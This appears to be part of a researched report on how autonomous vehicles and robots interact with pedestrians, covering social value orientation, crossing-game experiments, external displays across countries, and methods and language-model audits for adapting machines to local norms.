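Suppose that going first would save the vehicle 4 seconds and cost the pedestrian 6. A vehicle that counted only its own time would go first, and one that counted only the pedestrian's time would stop. Social value orientation describes everything in between with an angle, φ:

utility = cos φ × own gain + sin φ × other's gain

When φ is 0°, the vehicle counts only its own outcome. At 45° it counts both sides equally, and at 90° it counts only the pedestrian's outcome. At a negative angle, it would treat the pedestrian's loss as a gain. If yielding counts as zero, going first is worth 4 cos φ − 6 sin φ, which is positive when tan φ is less than 4/6. The vehicle therefore goes first at angles up to about 34° and yields above that.

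The time a pedestrian loses when the vehicle goes first depends on the traffic. Someone who wants a six-second gap waits about 2 seconds on average on a quiet street and about 32 seconds on a busy one, as calculated in an earlier section. These are roughly the times lost if no other driver stops.

| Time the pedestrian loses | Vehicle yields if φ is above |
|---|---|
| 2 s | 63° |
| 6 s | 34° |
| 32 s | 7° |

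A vehicle set to 20° would drive past the pedestrian on the quiet street and stop on the busy one. Only the traffic would differ, though someone comparing the two streets might think the vehicle followed different rules on each.

The formula counts a second spent in the rain the same as a second spent in a warm car, unless the designers decide otherwise. The designers also have to divide every benefit into "own" and "other's". *Measuring Sociality in Driving Interaction* (2023) points out that this is hard when both sides benefit from the same thing, such as avoiding a crash.

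### Estimating φ from how people drive

Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, used φ to predict what human drivers would do. They first estimated from recordings of traffic how much drivers cared about things like delay, comfort and distance from other cars. Their program then calculated the path a driver would take at different values of φ, assuming that each driver made the best response to the others. They estimated the driver's φ as the value whose path came closest to the actual one. A driver who dropped back to let someone in therefore got a higher φ than one who closed the gap.

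The method was tested on 92 merges on a US highway. The baseline program modeled each driver as planning alone and treating other cars as obstacles that stayed in their lanes.

| Assumption about drivers | Squared error in predicted position (baseline = 1) |
|---|---|
| They respond to each other, and all are selfish | 0.95 |
| Each has one φ, the best fit for the whole merge | 0.82 |
| Each has a φ that the program keeps re-estimating | 0.75 |

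Schwarting and colleagues describe the last result as a 25% reduction in error. Because the errors are squared, the typical distance between predicted and actual positions fell by only about 13%.

The estimates could also change within seconds. In one merge, a driver looked selfish at first, more generous while dropping back, and selfish again once the other car had merged. Tracking these changes helps with prediction, but they suggest that φ describes what a driver is doing at the moment more than what kind of person they are. A driver who dropped back to read a road sign would also look generous.

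The recordings included no pedestrians. According to VentureBeat's *MIT's AI scores driver egotism to make autonomous vehicles more assertive* (2019), the researchers said their system was not ready for public roads and planned to extend it to pedestrians and cyclists. *Interaction-aware Decision-making for Automated Vehicles using Social Value Orientation* (2022) later used the angle φ to make a vehicle yield to a pedestrian when necessary, and criticised the earlier approach for needing long calculations. Two completely altruistic vehicles at a junction would each wait for the other, and *Robustness and Adaptability of Reinforcement Learning based Cooperative Autonomous Driving* (2022) concluded that traffic as a whole does best with an angle between pure selfishness and pure altruism.

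### Different weights for different road users

A single angle treats everyone outside the vehicle alike. Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Empowering safer socially sensitive autonomous vehicles using human-plausible cognitive encoding*, give each category of road user its own weight. The vehicle estimates the risk in its encounter with each nearby road user, multiplies it by the weight for that category, and combines the results into an overall assessment that guides its decision.

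In 2,000 benchmark traffic scenarios, the method reduced total risk by 26.3% and the risk to vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians, by 22.9%. Vulnerable users therefore benefited slightly less than average in ordinary driving, although the extra weight should help them most. When there was an accident, protection improved by 51.7% for vulnerable users and by 17.6% for road users overall. These scenarios can't show how pedestrians would change their behaviour once they learned how cautious the vehicles were.

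Hai Yang, one of the researchers, told HKUST, a Hong Kong university involved in the work, that legal liability for accidents varies from place to place and that adjusting the weights would let vehicles "drive like locals". But a company could also give pedestrians less weight where the law is unlikely to hold it responsible for hitting them, even though they would be hurt just as badly.

### The game of chicken

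In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016) argues that pedestrians and drivers play a similar game at crossings. Pedestrians usually back down, even when they have right of way, because a collision would hurt them far more and the driver may be drunk or distracted. A self-driving vehicle is never drunk and stops when the law requires it to, so pedestrians who know this can walk out in front of it and expect it to stop.

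Şahin, Hemesath and Boll (2022), in *Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians*, illustrate the argument with invented payoffs. The vehicle's payoff comes first.

| | Pedestrian waits | Pedestrian walks |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle yields | −1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Vehicle drives on | 1, −1 | −100, −1,000 |

Waiting gives the pedestrian a payoff of −1 whatever the vehicle does. If the vehicle will stop with probability *p*, walking gives *p* − 1,000 × (1 − *p*) on average, which is better than −1 only when *p* is above 99.8%. A rational pedestrian will therefore wait if there is even a 1 in 500 chance that the vehicle won't stop.

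If the vehicle is certain to stop, walking is always 2 points better than waiting. Fines could remove this advantage, but if the police caught one offender in 50, the fine would have to be more than 100 times as bad for the pedestrian as waiting for one car.

The table's two stable outcomes are the customs described earlier, in which either pedestrians wait for cars or cars wait for pedestrians. In effect, Millard-Ball predicts that self-driving vehicles would move a city from the first to the second. Passengers would suffer, and UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars* quotes his comparison with driving down a street full of "unaccompanied five-year-old children". Pedestrians would gain a great deal. Cities could respond by fencing off the road and punishing jaywalkers, or by giving pedestrians more of the street.

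Pedestrians would also need less local knowledge if every vehicle were certain to stop. Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* describes a street in Rome where residents cross calmly while tourists hesitate and then dash. With vehicles that always stopped, the tourists could cross as calmly as the residents.

### Do people really walk out?

Şahin and colleagues tested the idea with 36 people at a German university, who played a virtual reality game about delivering pizza across a busy street. Traffic came in two waves about three seconds apart, which was too little time to cross safely. Participants could wait for the second wave to pass or step out in front of its first vehicle. They knew that self-driving vehicles would always stop and that human drivers might not.

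Participants stepped out in front of self-driving vehicles 73% of the time and in front of human drivers 26% of the time. Nearly all scored as prosocial on a standard test of social value orientation, so those who stepped out were not unusually selfish.

Participants could also ask a human driver to stop by making a gesture and pressing a button. In a second comparison, which covered only cases where the driver would stop if asked, they crossed 72% of the time in front of human drivers and 71% in front of self-driving vehicles. Şahin and colleagues conclude that participants responded to the risk rather than the automation. This contrasts with the games for money, in which Americans exploited algorithms. But participants crossed in front of human drivers after asking and getting an answer, while they could cross in front of self-driving vehicles without asking. The similar crossing rates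 therefore don't show that people were equally considerate.

The presence of other people also made a difference, as these estimates from the first comparison show.

| Who else was at the roadside | Participants who stepped out |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 38% |
| A police officer | 16% |
| A mother and child, waiting | 39% |
| Somebody who walked into the road | 74% |

The police officer noticed offenders only half the time, and the penalty was a few lost points. The effect of the person who walked out is harder to interpret, because that person also stopped the traffic, so participants could follow safely. The mother and child made no overall difference, though most participants said they would follow the rules in front of real children. An animated child may not make people feel they are setting a bad example.

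Participants in the experiment were sure that the vehicle would stop, but few people on a real street are that sure. Şahin and colleagues cite a virtual reality study of 180 people in which pedestrians took longer to start crossing when self-driving vehicles were present. They suggest that the people in that study were new to such vehicles, whereas their own participants behaved like people who had lived with them for years. If so, pedestrians should be hesitant at first and become bolder with experience. A later section covers what has happened on real streets.

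One proposed remedy is for the vehicle to occasionally move into a pedestrian's space without endangering them. To work, this would have to be unpleasant enough to make walking out at least 2 points less attractive in the payoff table. It would also be unpleasant for people who had the right to cross or were too slow to get out of the way.

### Signalling by movement

Drivers seldom signal explicitly to pedestrians. *A qualitative focus groups study* (Schwartz and Gronier, 2025) cites research in which fewer than 1% of vehicles flashed their headlights or sounded the horn to let a pedestrian cross, and about 4% of drivers waved. It also cites a study of a zebra crossing without lights, where most pedestrians watched what the car did, with 46% waiting until vehicles stopped and 18% until they slowed down.

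A self-driving vehicle can make its movements easier to interpret by braking early. From 30 km/h, a vehicle that brakes gently, at 1.8 m/s², must start about 1.5 seconds sooner than one that brakes hard, at 5 m/s², which gives the pedestrian longer to notice. The passenger reaches the stopping point about 1.5 seconds later, but may save time if the pedestrian crosses before the vehicle has to stop completely.

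In the virtual crossing that Martín Serrano and colleagues ran in Spain and Australia, participants in both countries stepped out with the vehicle further away when it braked gently than when it braked hard. But the gently braking vehicle had also approached more slowly, at 18 km/h instead of 30, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. Participants also rated the same hard braking as more aggressive when other, virtual pedestrians had walked out recklessly.

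A vehicle can also edge forward to show it is about to go. Human drivers do this all the time at American four-way stops, where cars are supposed to leave in the order they arrive. In *Developing Socially Acceptable Autonomous Vehicles*, Vinkhuyzen and Cefkin describe how social scientists at Nissan's research centre in Silicon Valley filmed junctions and interviewed the people using them. The centre wanted vehicles that were neither too aggressive nor always yielding, and that fitted into traffic without attracting much notice.

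At four-way stops, the ethnographers found a habit they called piggybacking. Suppose a blue car arrived before a yellow one but is blocked by a red car crossing the junction. If the yellow car's path is clear, it may go at the same time as the red car. This breaks the rule that cars go in order of arrival, but other drivers accept it because nobody loses any time. Nissan's engineers liked the idea, partly because their software already tracked who had arrived first.

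Other observations were much harder to turn into code. In one, two women stepped off the kerb, then stopped and pointed down the street while they worked out where to go. The waiting driver saw that they weren't crossing and drove on. A vehicle that detected only that two people were in the road would probably have kept waiting. Engineers may adopt the customs that fit their software, such as piggybacking, and neglect customs that matter more to pedestrians.

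Nissan's idea of social acceptability is also mostly about keeping traffic moving. This suits a four-way stop, where everyone gets a turn, better than the open stretch of road, where traffic may flow smoothly because pedestrians have given up trying to cross.

### Do external displays help?

The Nissan team also filmed a woman who held her companion back and waved a driver on, and the driver then waved the couple across. To replace such gestures, the team designed a strip of lights called the Intention Indicator. At first they wanted to use it to negotiate with people, but their vehicles couldn't perceive and respond to them quickly enough, so the strip showed only what the vehicle was about to do. It appeared on a Nissan concept car in October 2015. Vinkhuyzen and Cefkin themselves doubted whether the lights would add anything useful beyond the car's movement.

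Later experiments suggest that people can often manage without a display, but that a display helps if it matches the vehicle's movement. In *Hello, is it me you're stopping for?* (Lee et al., 2024), 30 people in virtual reality could tell from deceleration alone whether a vehicle was yielding. *Pedestrian and Passenger Interaction with Autonomous Vehicles* (Izquierdo, Alonso and colleagues, 2023) tested a real self-driving vehicle at a crossing. Its display influenced when pedestrians crossed if the vehicle also braked gently.

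*A Review of Virtual Reality Studies on Autonomous Vehicle–Pedestrian Interaction* (2024) likewise concludes that pedestrians still rely on the vehicle's movement, although they say they would like displays as well. In one study it covers, older adults found displays more useful than younger people did. Averaging results from mostly young participants could therefore underestimate how much displays help.

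Displays on some vehicles can affect how people respond to the rest. *Wait or cross?* (2026) summarises an experiment by Bindschädel and colleagues with 51 people in Weissach, Germany. Participants crossed earlier and felt safer when self-driving vehicles had displays. When only some vehicles had them, people became more cautious around those without. So if one company adds displays to its vehicles, pedestrians may start to hesitate in front of other companies' vehicles.

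The message a vehicle displays also matters. The 14 people in Schwartz and Gronier's focus groups preferred a green pedestrian crossing projected onto the road. It is easy to understand, but like a driver's wave, it can invite people to cross when another vehicle is coming. A light that means only "this vehicle is stopping" avoids this problem, provided people learn what it means.

### Displays in different countries

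A display's usefulness may depend on when people normally decide to cross. *eHMI* (Carmona, Guindel and colleagues, 2021) reports that German drivers are very willing to yield where pedestrians have priority, while pedestrians in China prefer to wait until a vehicle has stopped because they don't trust drivers. In the dashcam study, however, people in China started crossing sooner than anyone else, though those country rankings were unreliable.

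In virtual reality experiments in Germany, the United States and China, pedestrians had to judge whether a self-driving vehicle would yield. The vehicle signalled its intention with either a light band or a display. These signals helped people in Germany and the United States recognise when the vehicle was yielding, but the researchers did not report the same benefit for China. One possible explanation, based on Carmona and colleagues' account, is that people who always wait for a vehicle to stop gain little from a signal that it will. Researchers could test this by checking whether the signals help people in China who do step out before a vehicle has stopped.

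Other comparisons found less difference between countries. An online experiment first run in Germany, Japan and Singapore, then repeated in the Netherlands and Britain, produced similar patterns in all five. In two other studies, people repeatedly encountered vehicles with light strips, 24 of them in virtual reality in Germany and 28 online in Germany and the United States. Trust, understanding and perceived safety improved, and the benefits were consistent across the two countries. But if the 28 were evenly split between countries, the online study had a good chance of detecting only differences of about one standard deviation or more.

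*Teaching Cars How to Speak Human*, a thesis from Delft University of Technology, instead recommends adapting displays to each culture. It compared seven ways for a vehicle to communicate, including screens, LEDs, a directed beam of sound and tilting its body, in China, Germany and the United States. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the other findings, because people in two countries may prefer different displays and still understand the same light band equally well. For safety, understanding matters more than preference, so a common light signal with local variations in style might work. But none of the comparisons that found similar responses included China, so it would be premature to make one signal standard everywhere.

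### Displays in a shared space

In a shared space, planners have removed kerbs, markings and signals, and a vehicle may pass people who are standing and talking. *From Passersby to Placemaking* (Wang, Tomitsch and colleagues, 2026) tested four vehicle displays for one such street in Sydney by showing 25 people a virtual reality scene based on film of the street. In the scene, a small passenger vehicle approached at walking pace and stopped about two metres away. All four designs had a pulsing band of light on the front of the vehicle, and three added something else. Participants ranked the designs from 1 (best) to 4.

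| Design | What it added to the light band | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| Step | Paving tiles lit up as the vehicle rolled over them | 1.84 |
| Wave | Glowing waves projected on the ground | 2.32 |
| Baseline | Nothing | 2.80 |
| Glow | The whole vehicle pulsed blue | 3.04 |

Wang and colleagues report that people significantly preferred step to every other design, including wave, but their numbers don't support this. The usual test for rankings gives 12.7 for these averages, not the 51.3 in the paper. With the lower value, the preference for step over glow is still clear, but step's lead over wave could easily be chance.

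Glow was meant to emphasise that the vehicle was stopping, and the researchers had told all participants in advance that the light band meant the vehicle would give way. Even so, eight of the 25 said in their comments that they took glow as a signal to move, often because it reminded them of an emergency vehicle. Passers-by given no explanation would probably misread it more often.

The tiles in that step lit up only under the vehicle, but some participants thought they showed where it was going to drive, and one liked being able to see where not to stand. In a real square, someone who made the same mistake might think it was safe to stand on an unlit tile directly in front of the vehicle.

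## How can a machine learn the norms of a new place?

A self-driving vehicle that handles pedestrians well in one city may misjudge them in another. Its developers can change its settings for the new region, retrain it on local recordings, have a language model look up the local rules, or let it learn from how people react to it. Each method suits some kinds of norms better than others.

### Changing the settings

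The simplest method is for engineers to change a few numbers in a settings file. In the single-file walking experiments, people kept closer together in India than in Germany, so engineers could give a robot that joins queues a different following distance in each country. They can check such a setting quickly and undo it if it is wrong. The method works well for conventions such as which side to pass on, where there are only two options and any local knows which applies.

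But people can only change a setting that engineers thought to include, and engineers may not realise that something they take for granted varies between places. The number of rules is another problem. In *Driving Everywhere with Large Language Model Policy Adaptation*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that writing out a whole traffic code as formal logic is impractical because it has so many rules and exceptions, and engineers would have to encode new rules for every region. Their example is turning right at a red light, which drivers may generally do in San Francisco but not in New York City.

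A regional setting also treats everyone in the region alike. The Indian spacing comes from a single group of men, but a robot would apply it to every queue, from a village clinic to Delhi airport.

### Retraining on local data

Retraining replaces hand-set numbers with patterns that software finds in local recordings. Collecting recordings is expensive, so developers want to know how much of an existing model still works abroad. *Predicting Pedestrian Crossing Behavior in Germany and Japan* (Zhang, Sprenger and colleagues, 2024) tested this with data from Saarbrücken and Tokyo.

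In each city, 60 people wore virtual reality headsets and each crossed the same two-lane street 60 times. Cars came from both directions at 30 km/h, with gaps of 2.5 to 8.5 seconds between them. A quarter of the trials had a zebra crossing, where cars stopped for anyone nearby. In half of the trials, virtual pedestrians also crossed, sometimes through a risky four-second gap.

Participants in Tokyo were more cautious than those in Saarbrücken. Away from the zebra crossing, they waited a median of 12.7 seconds, compared with 9.5. The median gap that people accepted when crossing alone was 6.5 seconds in both cities, but the German participants' choices varied more. When virtual pedestrians took a risky gap, the German median fell to 5.5 seconds, while the Japanese median stayed the same.

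The researchers trained small neural networks, programs that learn patterns from examples, on data from one country and tested them on the other. The networks predicted which gap a person would take, whether they would use the zebra crossing, and what path they would follow across the road.

| Prediction | Tested in | Model trained in the same country | Model trained in the other country |
|---|---|---|---|
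| Size of gap (average error) | Germany | 1.13 s | 1.10 s |
| | Japan | 1.03 s | 1.07 s |
| Use of the zebra (correct) | Germany | 93.7% | 91.3% |
| | Japan | 94.5% | 91.7% |
| Path, predicted before the person steps out (average error) | Germany | 0.74 m | 0.74 m |
| | Japan | 0.84 m | 1.21 m |

Gap predictions transferred well, partly because they were not very accurate to begin with. Even a local model was off by more than a second on average. Accuracy for the zebra crossing predictions fell by only two or three percentage points, but in Japan the error rate rose by half, from 5.5% to 8.3%.

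Models that predict pedestrians' paths transferred from Japan to Germany but not from Germany to Japan. Most of the error came from people who crossed away from the zebra crossing, whose paths the German model missed by 2 m on average. Japanese participants who crossed there tended to walk straight over, while the Germans' paths ran closer to the zebra crossing, as if they were still considering using it. A developer who had tested only the Japanese model in Germany would have wrongly concluded that such models transfer well between the two countries.

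Once someone had stepped out, it hardly mattered which country's data the model had trained on. Zhang and colleagues gave another type of model the distances to the cars and the zebra crossing at that moment. Its average error in Japan was 0.47 m whether it had trained on German or Japanese data. But a vehicle has more time to respond to a prediction made while the person is still on the kerb.

The researchers also pooled the data from Germany and Japan. Adding each person's country to this second type of model left its average path-prediction error at 0.73 m. Grouping people by which of three kinds of path they took, regardless of country, reduced the error to 0.65 m, even though each new person's group had to be estimated. For these pedestrians, knowing whether someone was heading for the zebra crossing improved predictions more than knowing which country they were in.

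The virtual traffic was identical in both cities, so the experiment could only measure differences that people brought with them. Real streets in Saarbrücken and Tokyo also differ in layout and in how drivers behave, so a model might lose more accuracy on real streets. Zhang and colleagues attribute the differences in behaviour to culture rather than to age or individual variation, because the results were similar when they matched participants by age. But they tested only one city per country, so they can't tell whether the differences are between the countries or only between the two cities.

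Retraining can also teach a machine bad local habits. A model trained to imitate drivers in Portland could learn to stop less readily for Black pedestrians, as an earlier section explained. Recordings made before the machine arrives are also limited because they show how people behave around human drivers, not around the machine.

### What Waymo says about Tokyo and London

Waymo, a sister company of Google that runs driverless taxis in the United States, is preparing to open in both cities. This account comes mostly from the company. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo to Begin Data Collection in Tokyo With Driver-Operated Test Rides* (2025), Waymo planned to start in Tokyo with 25 cars driven by people, to map the streets and learn about local driving patterns. A director of its partner, the taxi firm Nihon Kotsu, says in a March post by Waymo (2026) that the firm's drivers have supplied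 driving data since April 2025 to adapt the system to Tokyo.

By September, Waymo's cars had spent a year driving themselves under the supervision of Nihon Kotsu staff, according to the company's *Opening our doors to Tokyo riders in 2027*. Waymo says the cars learned "the streets like a local", including narrow neighbourhood roads and dense crowds. It hopes to carry its first passengers without a driver in 2027, if regulators agree.

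Waymo (2026) describes testing its cars for London on a closed course, then driving them tens of thousands of miles with local professionals at the wheel. Engineers used the data they gathered to train the system in a simulated London. Eastern Eye quotes Waymo's head of policy for the UK and EU as saying that the cars are learning about zebra crossings, which differ from American crosswalks. Koopman adds in *How do you teach a robotaxi London?* that Waymo has spent months working with the police and ambulance services.

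These accounts describe a sensible mix of retraining and supervised practice, but none of the three about Tokyo names a behaviour the company changed. It would be useful to know, for example, how the London cars treat someone waiting at a side road, where most drivers in the London observational study did not give way. That may depend on whether Waymo's local drivers follow the Highway Code or drive like other Londoners.

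Professional drivers are also an unusual sample. A Tokyo taxi driver with a passenger may brake more gently than most people, or pull over in places where others wouldn't. A fleet trained on such drivers would learn the habits of taxi drivers as well as the norms of the city.

### Looking up the written rules

A human driver who moves abroad can read the local handbook. Li and colleagues built LLaDA, a system that has a language model do the same. It needs four pieces of text: the vehicle's plan, a description of the scene, a note of anything unexpected, and the local driver's handbook.

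Suppose a vehicle in New York plans to turn right at a red light and another driver honks. LLaDA first prompts GPT-4 for one or two keywords that sum up the situation. It then searches the handbook for paragraphs containing those words. Finally, it gives GPT-4 those paragraphs and the original plan and prompts it for a new plan, which in this case is to wait for the green light. To adapt the system to a new place, engineers only have to swap the handbook, without retraining anything.

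The keyword search is a weak point. If GPT-4 supplied only "yield" as a search term, the search would find nothing in a British handbook that always says "give way".

LLaDA's advice in some of the paper's own examples also omits details that matter. For a driver stuck behind a slow car in London, the advice was to overtake on the right, on the grounds that overtaking on the left is illegal. But the Highway Code's rule against overtaking on the left is not one of its "MUST" rules, which are the legal requirements. For a driver on a German motorway with an emergency vehicle behind, the advice was to move to the right. When traffic there slows to walking pace, drivers in the left-hand lane must move left and everyone else must move right to open a corridor between them. A driver in the left-hand lane who followed LLaDA's advice would block that corridor.

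Li and colleagues tested whether the method improves actual driving. They took a planner trained on recordings from Singapore, where traffic keeps left, and ran it on recordings from Boston, where it keeps right. The table shows how far its planned path was from the human driver's over three seconds, and how often that path would have hit something.

| | Average distance from the human's path | Collisions |
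|---|---|---|
| Singapore planner | 0.63 m | 0.58% |
| Singapore planner with LLaDA | 0.62 m | 0.56% |

The improvement is tiny. One likely reason is that local rules seldom affect where a car goes in the next three seconds, since it usually stays in its lane. A fairer test would use only moments when the two cities' rules require different actions.

The other tests provide little evidence about adaptation. Li and colleagues checked 200 situations involving stop signs, red lights, heavy rain or pedestrians in the road, and found no dangerous advice. But drivers should stop at a red light in every country, so a system with no information about local rules could also pass. In a survey, 24 people rated LLaDA's advice in eight cases, and 83% of their answers called it very or extremely helpful. Three quarters of the respondents were from the United States, and most of the rules they judged were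 foreign.

In 2024 the system was too slow to steer a moving vehicle, and it depended on accurate descriptions of the scene. Faster and better models can reduce both problems, but they can't supply what the handbook leaves out, such as what Londoners do at side roads or how much room a pedestrian wants. LLaDA also needs a signal that its plan is wrong. In the New York example that signal is a horn, which would be unreliable where drivers honk merely to announce that they are there.

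### Learning from people's reactions

A machine could instead start cautiously and adjust to how people respond. It can learn a convention very quickly this way. Suppose a robot arrives in a town where 95% of people keep to the same side, but it has no information about which side. If the first person it sees keeps left, "left" becomes 19 times as likely as "right". If the second person does too, "left" becomes 361 times as likely.

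It takes much longer to learn how close to pass, because few people complain. Suppose 2% of passers-by visibly object when a robot passes at 0.6 m and 1% object at 1 m. The robot would have to pass about 2,300 people at each distance to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference with a standard statistical test. It would also keep annoying people at 0.6 m while it collected the data.

People's reactions can also mislead the robot. When people step aside, as many in the golf cart survey said they would, the robot could mistake fear for consent. People who dislike the robot most may start using another entrance, so it never sees their reactions. If regular visitors have learned to leave a pushy robot plenty of space, it may record that distance as the local custom.

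This method works best when a machine meets the same people repeatedly, like the care-home robot described earlier. In a station, developers would have to pool people's reactions to many robots over many days. They would also need to limit what the robots may learn. Otherwise, a group of teenagers who enjoy making a robot stop could teach it to avoid their street.

### Do language models know local norms?

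Language models are trained on handbooks, travel guides and arguments about queue-jumping in dozens of languages, so they might already contain information about how manners differ. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (Ng and Kasneci, 2026) examined part of this question by testing whether a model's choices about whom to help vary between countries as people's do.

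The researchers took three preferences from the Moral Machine, the online survey about unavoidable crashes, and changed the question from "whom to spare" to "whom to help first". Their nine scenarios covered many against few, young against old, and high against low status, across care, education and public services. For example, a hotel robot must choose between evacuating three wheelchair users and evacuating one, a companion robot between a distressed child and a grandparent, and a ticket robot between a celebrity and an ordinary traveller.

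The models were GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, Mistral Large and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. Each answered under four kinds of instructions, in English for the US, Chinese for China, Japanese for Japan and Spanish for Mexico. The researchers ran every combination 100 times, which gives 4 × 9 × 4 × 4 × 100 = 57,600 decisions.

### How the ordering test works

Nobody had asked people in these countries whom a hotel robot should evacuate first, so Ng and Kasneci couldn't compare percentages and compared the order of the countries instead. The Moral Machine scores for favouring the larger group run from 0 for the country with the weakest preference to 1 for the country with the strongest. The US scores 0.68, Mexico 0.53, China 0.21 and Japan 0.00. Even in Japan, people spared the larger group about 69% of the time, based on an AMCE of 0.374.

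Four countries make six pairs. A pair counts as +1 if the model favours the larger group more often in the country with the higher score, −1 if it does the opposite, and 0 if there is no difference. Kendall's τ is the total divided by six. The percentages below are invented.

| How often the model helps the many first | US | Mexico | China | Japan | τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual differences | 95% | 85% | 75% | 65% | 1 |
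| Always the many | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| One exception in Japan | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% | 0.5 |
| Nearly always the few | 4% | 3% | 2% | 1% | 1 |

The test works as intended in the top two rows. The third row shows that a single answer out of 400 can raise the result from 0 to 0.5, and the last shows that a model can get full marks while going against the majority in all four countries. Ng and Kasneci therefore also recorded which option each model usually chose and how much its answers varied.

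### What the models did

Over all 864 pairs, τ was 0.09, barely better than ignoring the country. Mistral Large did best at 0.32, while the other three models were between −0.05 and 0.07. In just over half of all combinations, the model gave the same answer all 100 times. GPT-4o was especially rigid when weighing many against few, and in 83% of those results Ng and Kasneci found no sign that it distinguished between countries.

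The models also disagreed with each other. In English, DeepSeek R1 helped the higher-status person first in about 3% of decisions, while Gemini did so in 90%. A station supplier's choice of model could therefore affect whether a celebrity gets the next ticket.

Ng and Kasneci report that calibration was nearly twice as good for English and Spanish as for Chinese and Japanese. They counted a result as well calibrated if the model got the order right more often than wrong in comparisons with the other three countries, and chose the option that the crash survey favoured (the many, the young or the higher-status person) at least half the time. The last column below uses only the first condition and comes from adding up the paper's counts.

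| | Right order and favoured option | Right order, either option |
|---|---|---|
| US, English | 31% | 39% |
| Mexico, Spanish | 32% | 40% |
| China, Chinese | 19% | 37% |
| Japan, Japanese | 17% | 44% |

When results are judged on order alone, the Western advantage disappears and Japanese does best. China and Japan have the lower scores for favouring the many, so a model gets the order right there by choosing the many less often, which can easily mean less than half the time. In English, a model can get the order right by choosing the many every time, and about 70% of the successes in English and Spanish were fixed or nearly fixed answers of this kind. Among the results in the right order, more went against the survey's favoured option in Chinese and Japanese than in English and Spanish, but this doesn't show that the models knew less about how China and Japan compare with other countries.

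Instructions made some difference. The average τ for each kind was:

| Instructions | τ |
|---|---|
| The scenario alone | 0.05 |
| Adding which country the robot is in | 0.05 |
| Also asking for step-by-step reasoning | −0.08 |
| Also adding contrasting examples of local preferences | 0.32 |

The contrasting examples told the models, for instance, that people in a country often put the many first but sometimes the few. They were the only instructions that helped consistently, raising the share of results in the right order for all four models. However, the researchers based the examples on the same Moral Machine scores that they used for marking, so the models had hints about the answers. The researchers reply that hints alone would have helped more evenly. With the examples, the share in the right order rose from 31% to 81% for status but fell from 46% to 25% for many against few. This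 shows that hints don't always work, but not that the models knew the norms when the hints did work.

The test's biggest weakness is the survey it uses as a standard. Answers from 2016 and 2017 about who should die in a crash may not predict who people think should get a therapy session first. The answers about status may not even reflect what people endorse, because most people preferred equal treatment when they could choose it. A robot that scored well on status might be reproducing a bias.

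The option that the survey favoured always came first in the question, and each combination of topic and setting had only one scenario. Because country and language changed together, the test can't show which affected the answers. Companies have since released newer models than the four tested, and these results are a poor guide to how those would do.

### Bigger models and borrowed identities

Bigger models do resemble people more closely in crash dilemmas. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, compared 75 versions of language models, from 0.27 billion to 1,000 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). He calculated nine AMCEs for each and measured the distance from the human values. The distance shrank in proportion to

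size^(−0.10)

Making a model ten times bigger brings its judgements about 21% closer to people's. Halving the distance would take a model about 1,000 times bigger. Models trained to reason at length also made judgements closer to people's, particularly the small ones.

But Takemoto measured the distance from the worldwide average. A model that matched the average could give identical answers in Tokyo and Mexico City, and would then score zero on Ng and Kasneci's ordering test. This may also be why reasoning seemed to help in one study and not in the other. Reasoning can bring a model closer to what people in general prefer without teaching it how preferences differ between cultures.

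Developers could try telling a model to answer as a local. Kim, Kwon and colleagues gave GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 identities such as "Japanese", "German", "very religious" or "progressive", and compared the models' answers with those of the matching groups of people (*Exploring Persona-Dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment*, 2025).

The models exaggerated political differences. Human conservatives and progressives gave similar answers, but GPT-4o's answers changed a lot with the politics it was assigned. When answering as a progressive, it reversed its preference for people of high status. None of the human groups reversed any of the nine preferences.

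For Eastern nationalities, GPT-4o's distance from the matching human answers was 0.72, slightly better than the 0.84 for Western ones. That is still a large error, equivalent to being wrong by 0.24 on each of the nine AMCEs, while the full range between countries for saving more lives is only about 0.2. These models are old, but the check is worth repeating on new ones, because a model whose error is larger than the difference between two countries can't reliably be used to adapt a robot's behavior to each.

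### Norm or stereotype?

A machine can score well on a test of local behaviour and still have learned very little. A program that had learned only that Japanese people wait for green would correctly predict what 94% of the pedestrians who arrived on red in Nagoya did, but it would never warn the vehicle about the rest, who crossed on red. If it had also learned that these exceptions come in the last few seconds of the red light, it could have the vehicle ready to brake then.

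By changing the situation and the people separately, developers can test whether a program relies on norms for how to act in a situation or on stereotypes about how a kind of person behaves. They could give it a recording from Saarbrücken labelled "Tokyo". If its predictions are very different from those it makes with the correct label, it is relying on the label. They could also change a simulated pedestrian's apparent ethnicity and keep the street the same. The program should predict that someone of Japanese descent at a German crossing will behave much like anyone else there.

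Testing in a second city in the same country would help too. If a model trained in Saarbrücken did as badly in Hamburg as in Tokyo, it would not have learned a German norm. The test should also measure how much behaviour varies, since comparing only the median gaps in Saarbrücken and Tokyo would not have shown that the Germans varied more.

Accurate predictions of behaviour are still not enough, because a social norm also depends on what people expect of each other. A program could correctly predict that 31% of London drivers will give way at a side road but fail to predict whether pedestrians resent the other 69%. To test whether a program has learned the norm, researchers would have to ask a cross-section of residents what they expect and approve of, and compare the program's answers with theirs. A good score on GeoDrive-Bench, the test of regional driving knowledge described earlier, can't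 replace this, because it shows only that a model's answers match those of the test's designers.

The most direct test would be for a city to run the same delivery robot with its home settings, the new local settings and a third city's settings, for a few weeks each, without telling residents which were in use. If the local settings caused no fewer blocked paths, sudden stops or complaints than the third city's, the adaptation would have made no improvement that residents could notice.

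Such a trial can also reveal norms that no recording of human behaviour contains. Before the first delivery robot arrives, a town has no custom about whether people should step aside for it, or whether it may wait in the shade of a full bus shelter. Residents work these things out once the robot is there, so even a machine that already knew every local custom would have to learn the new ones.

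## What has happened where these machines already share the street?

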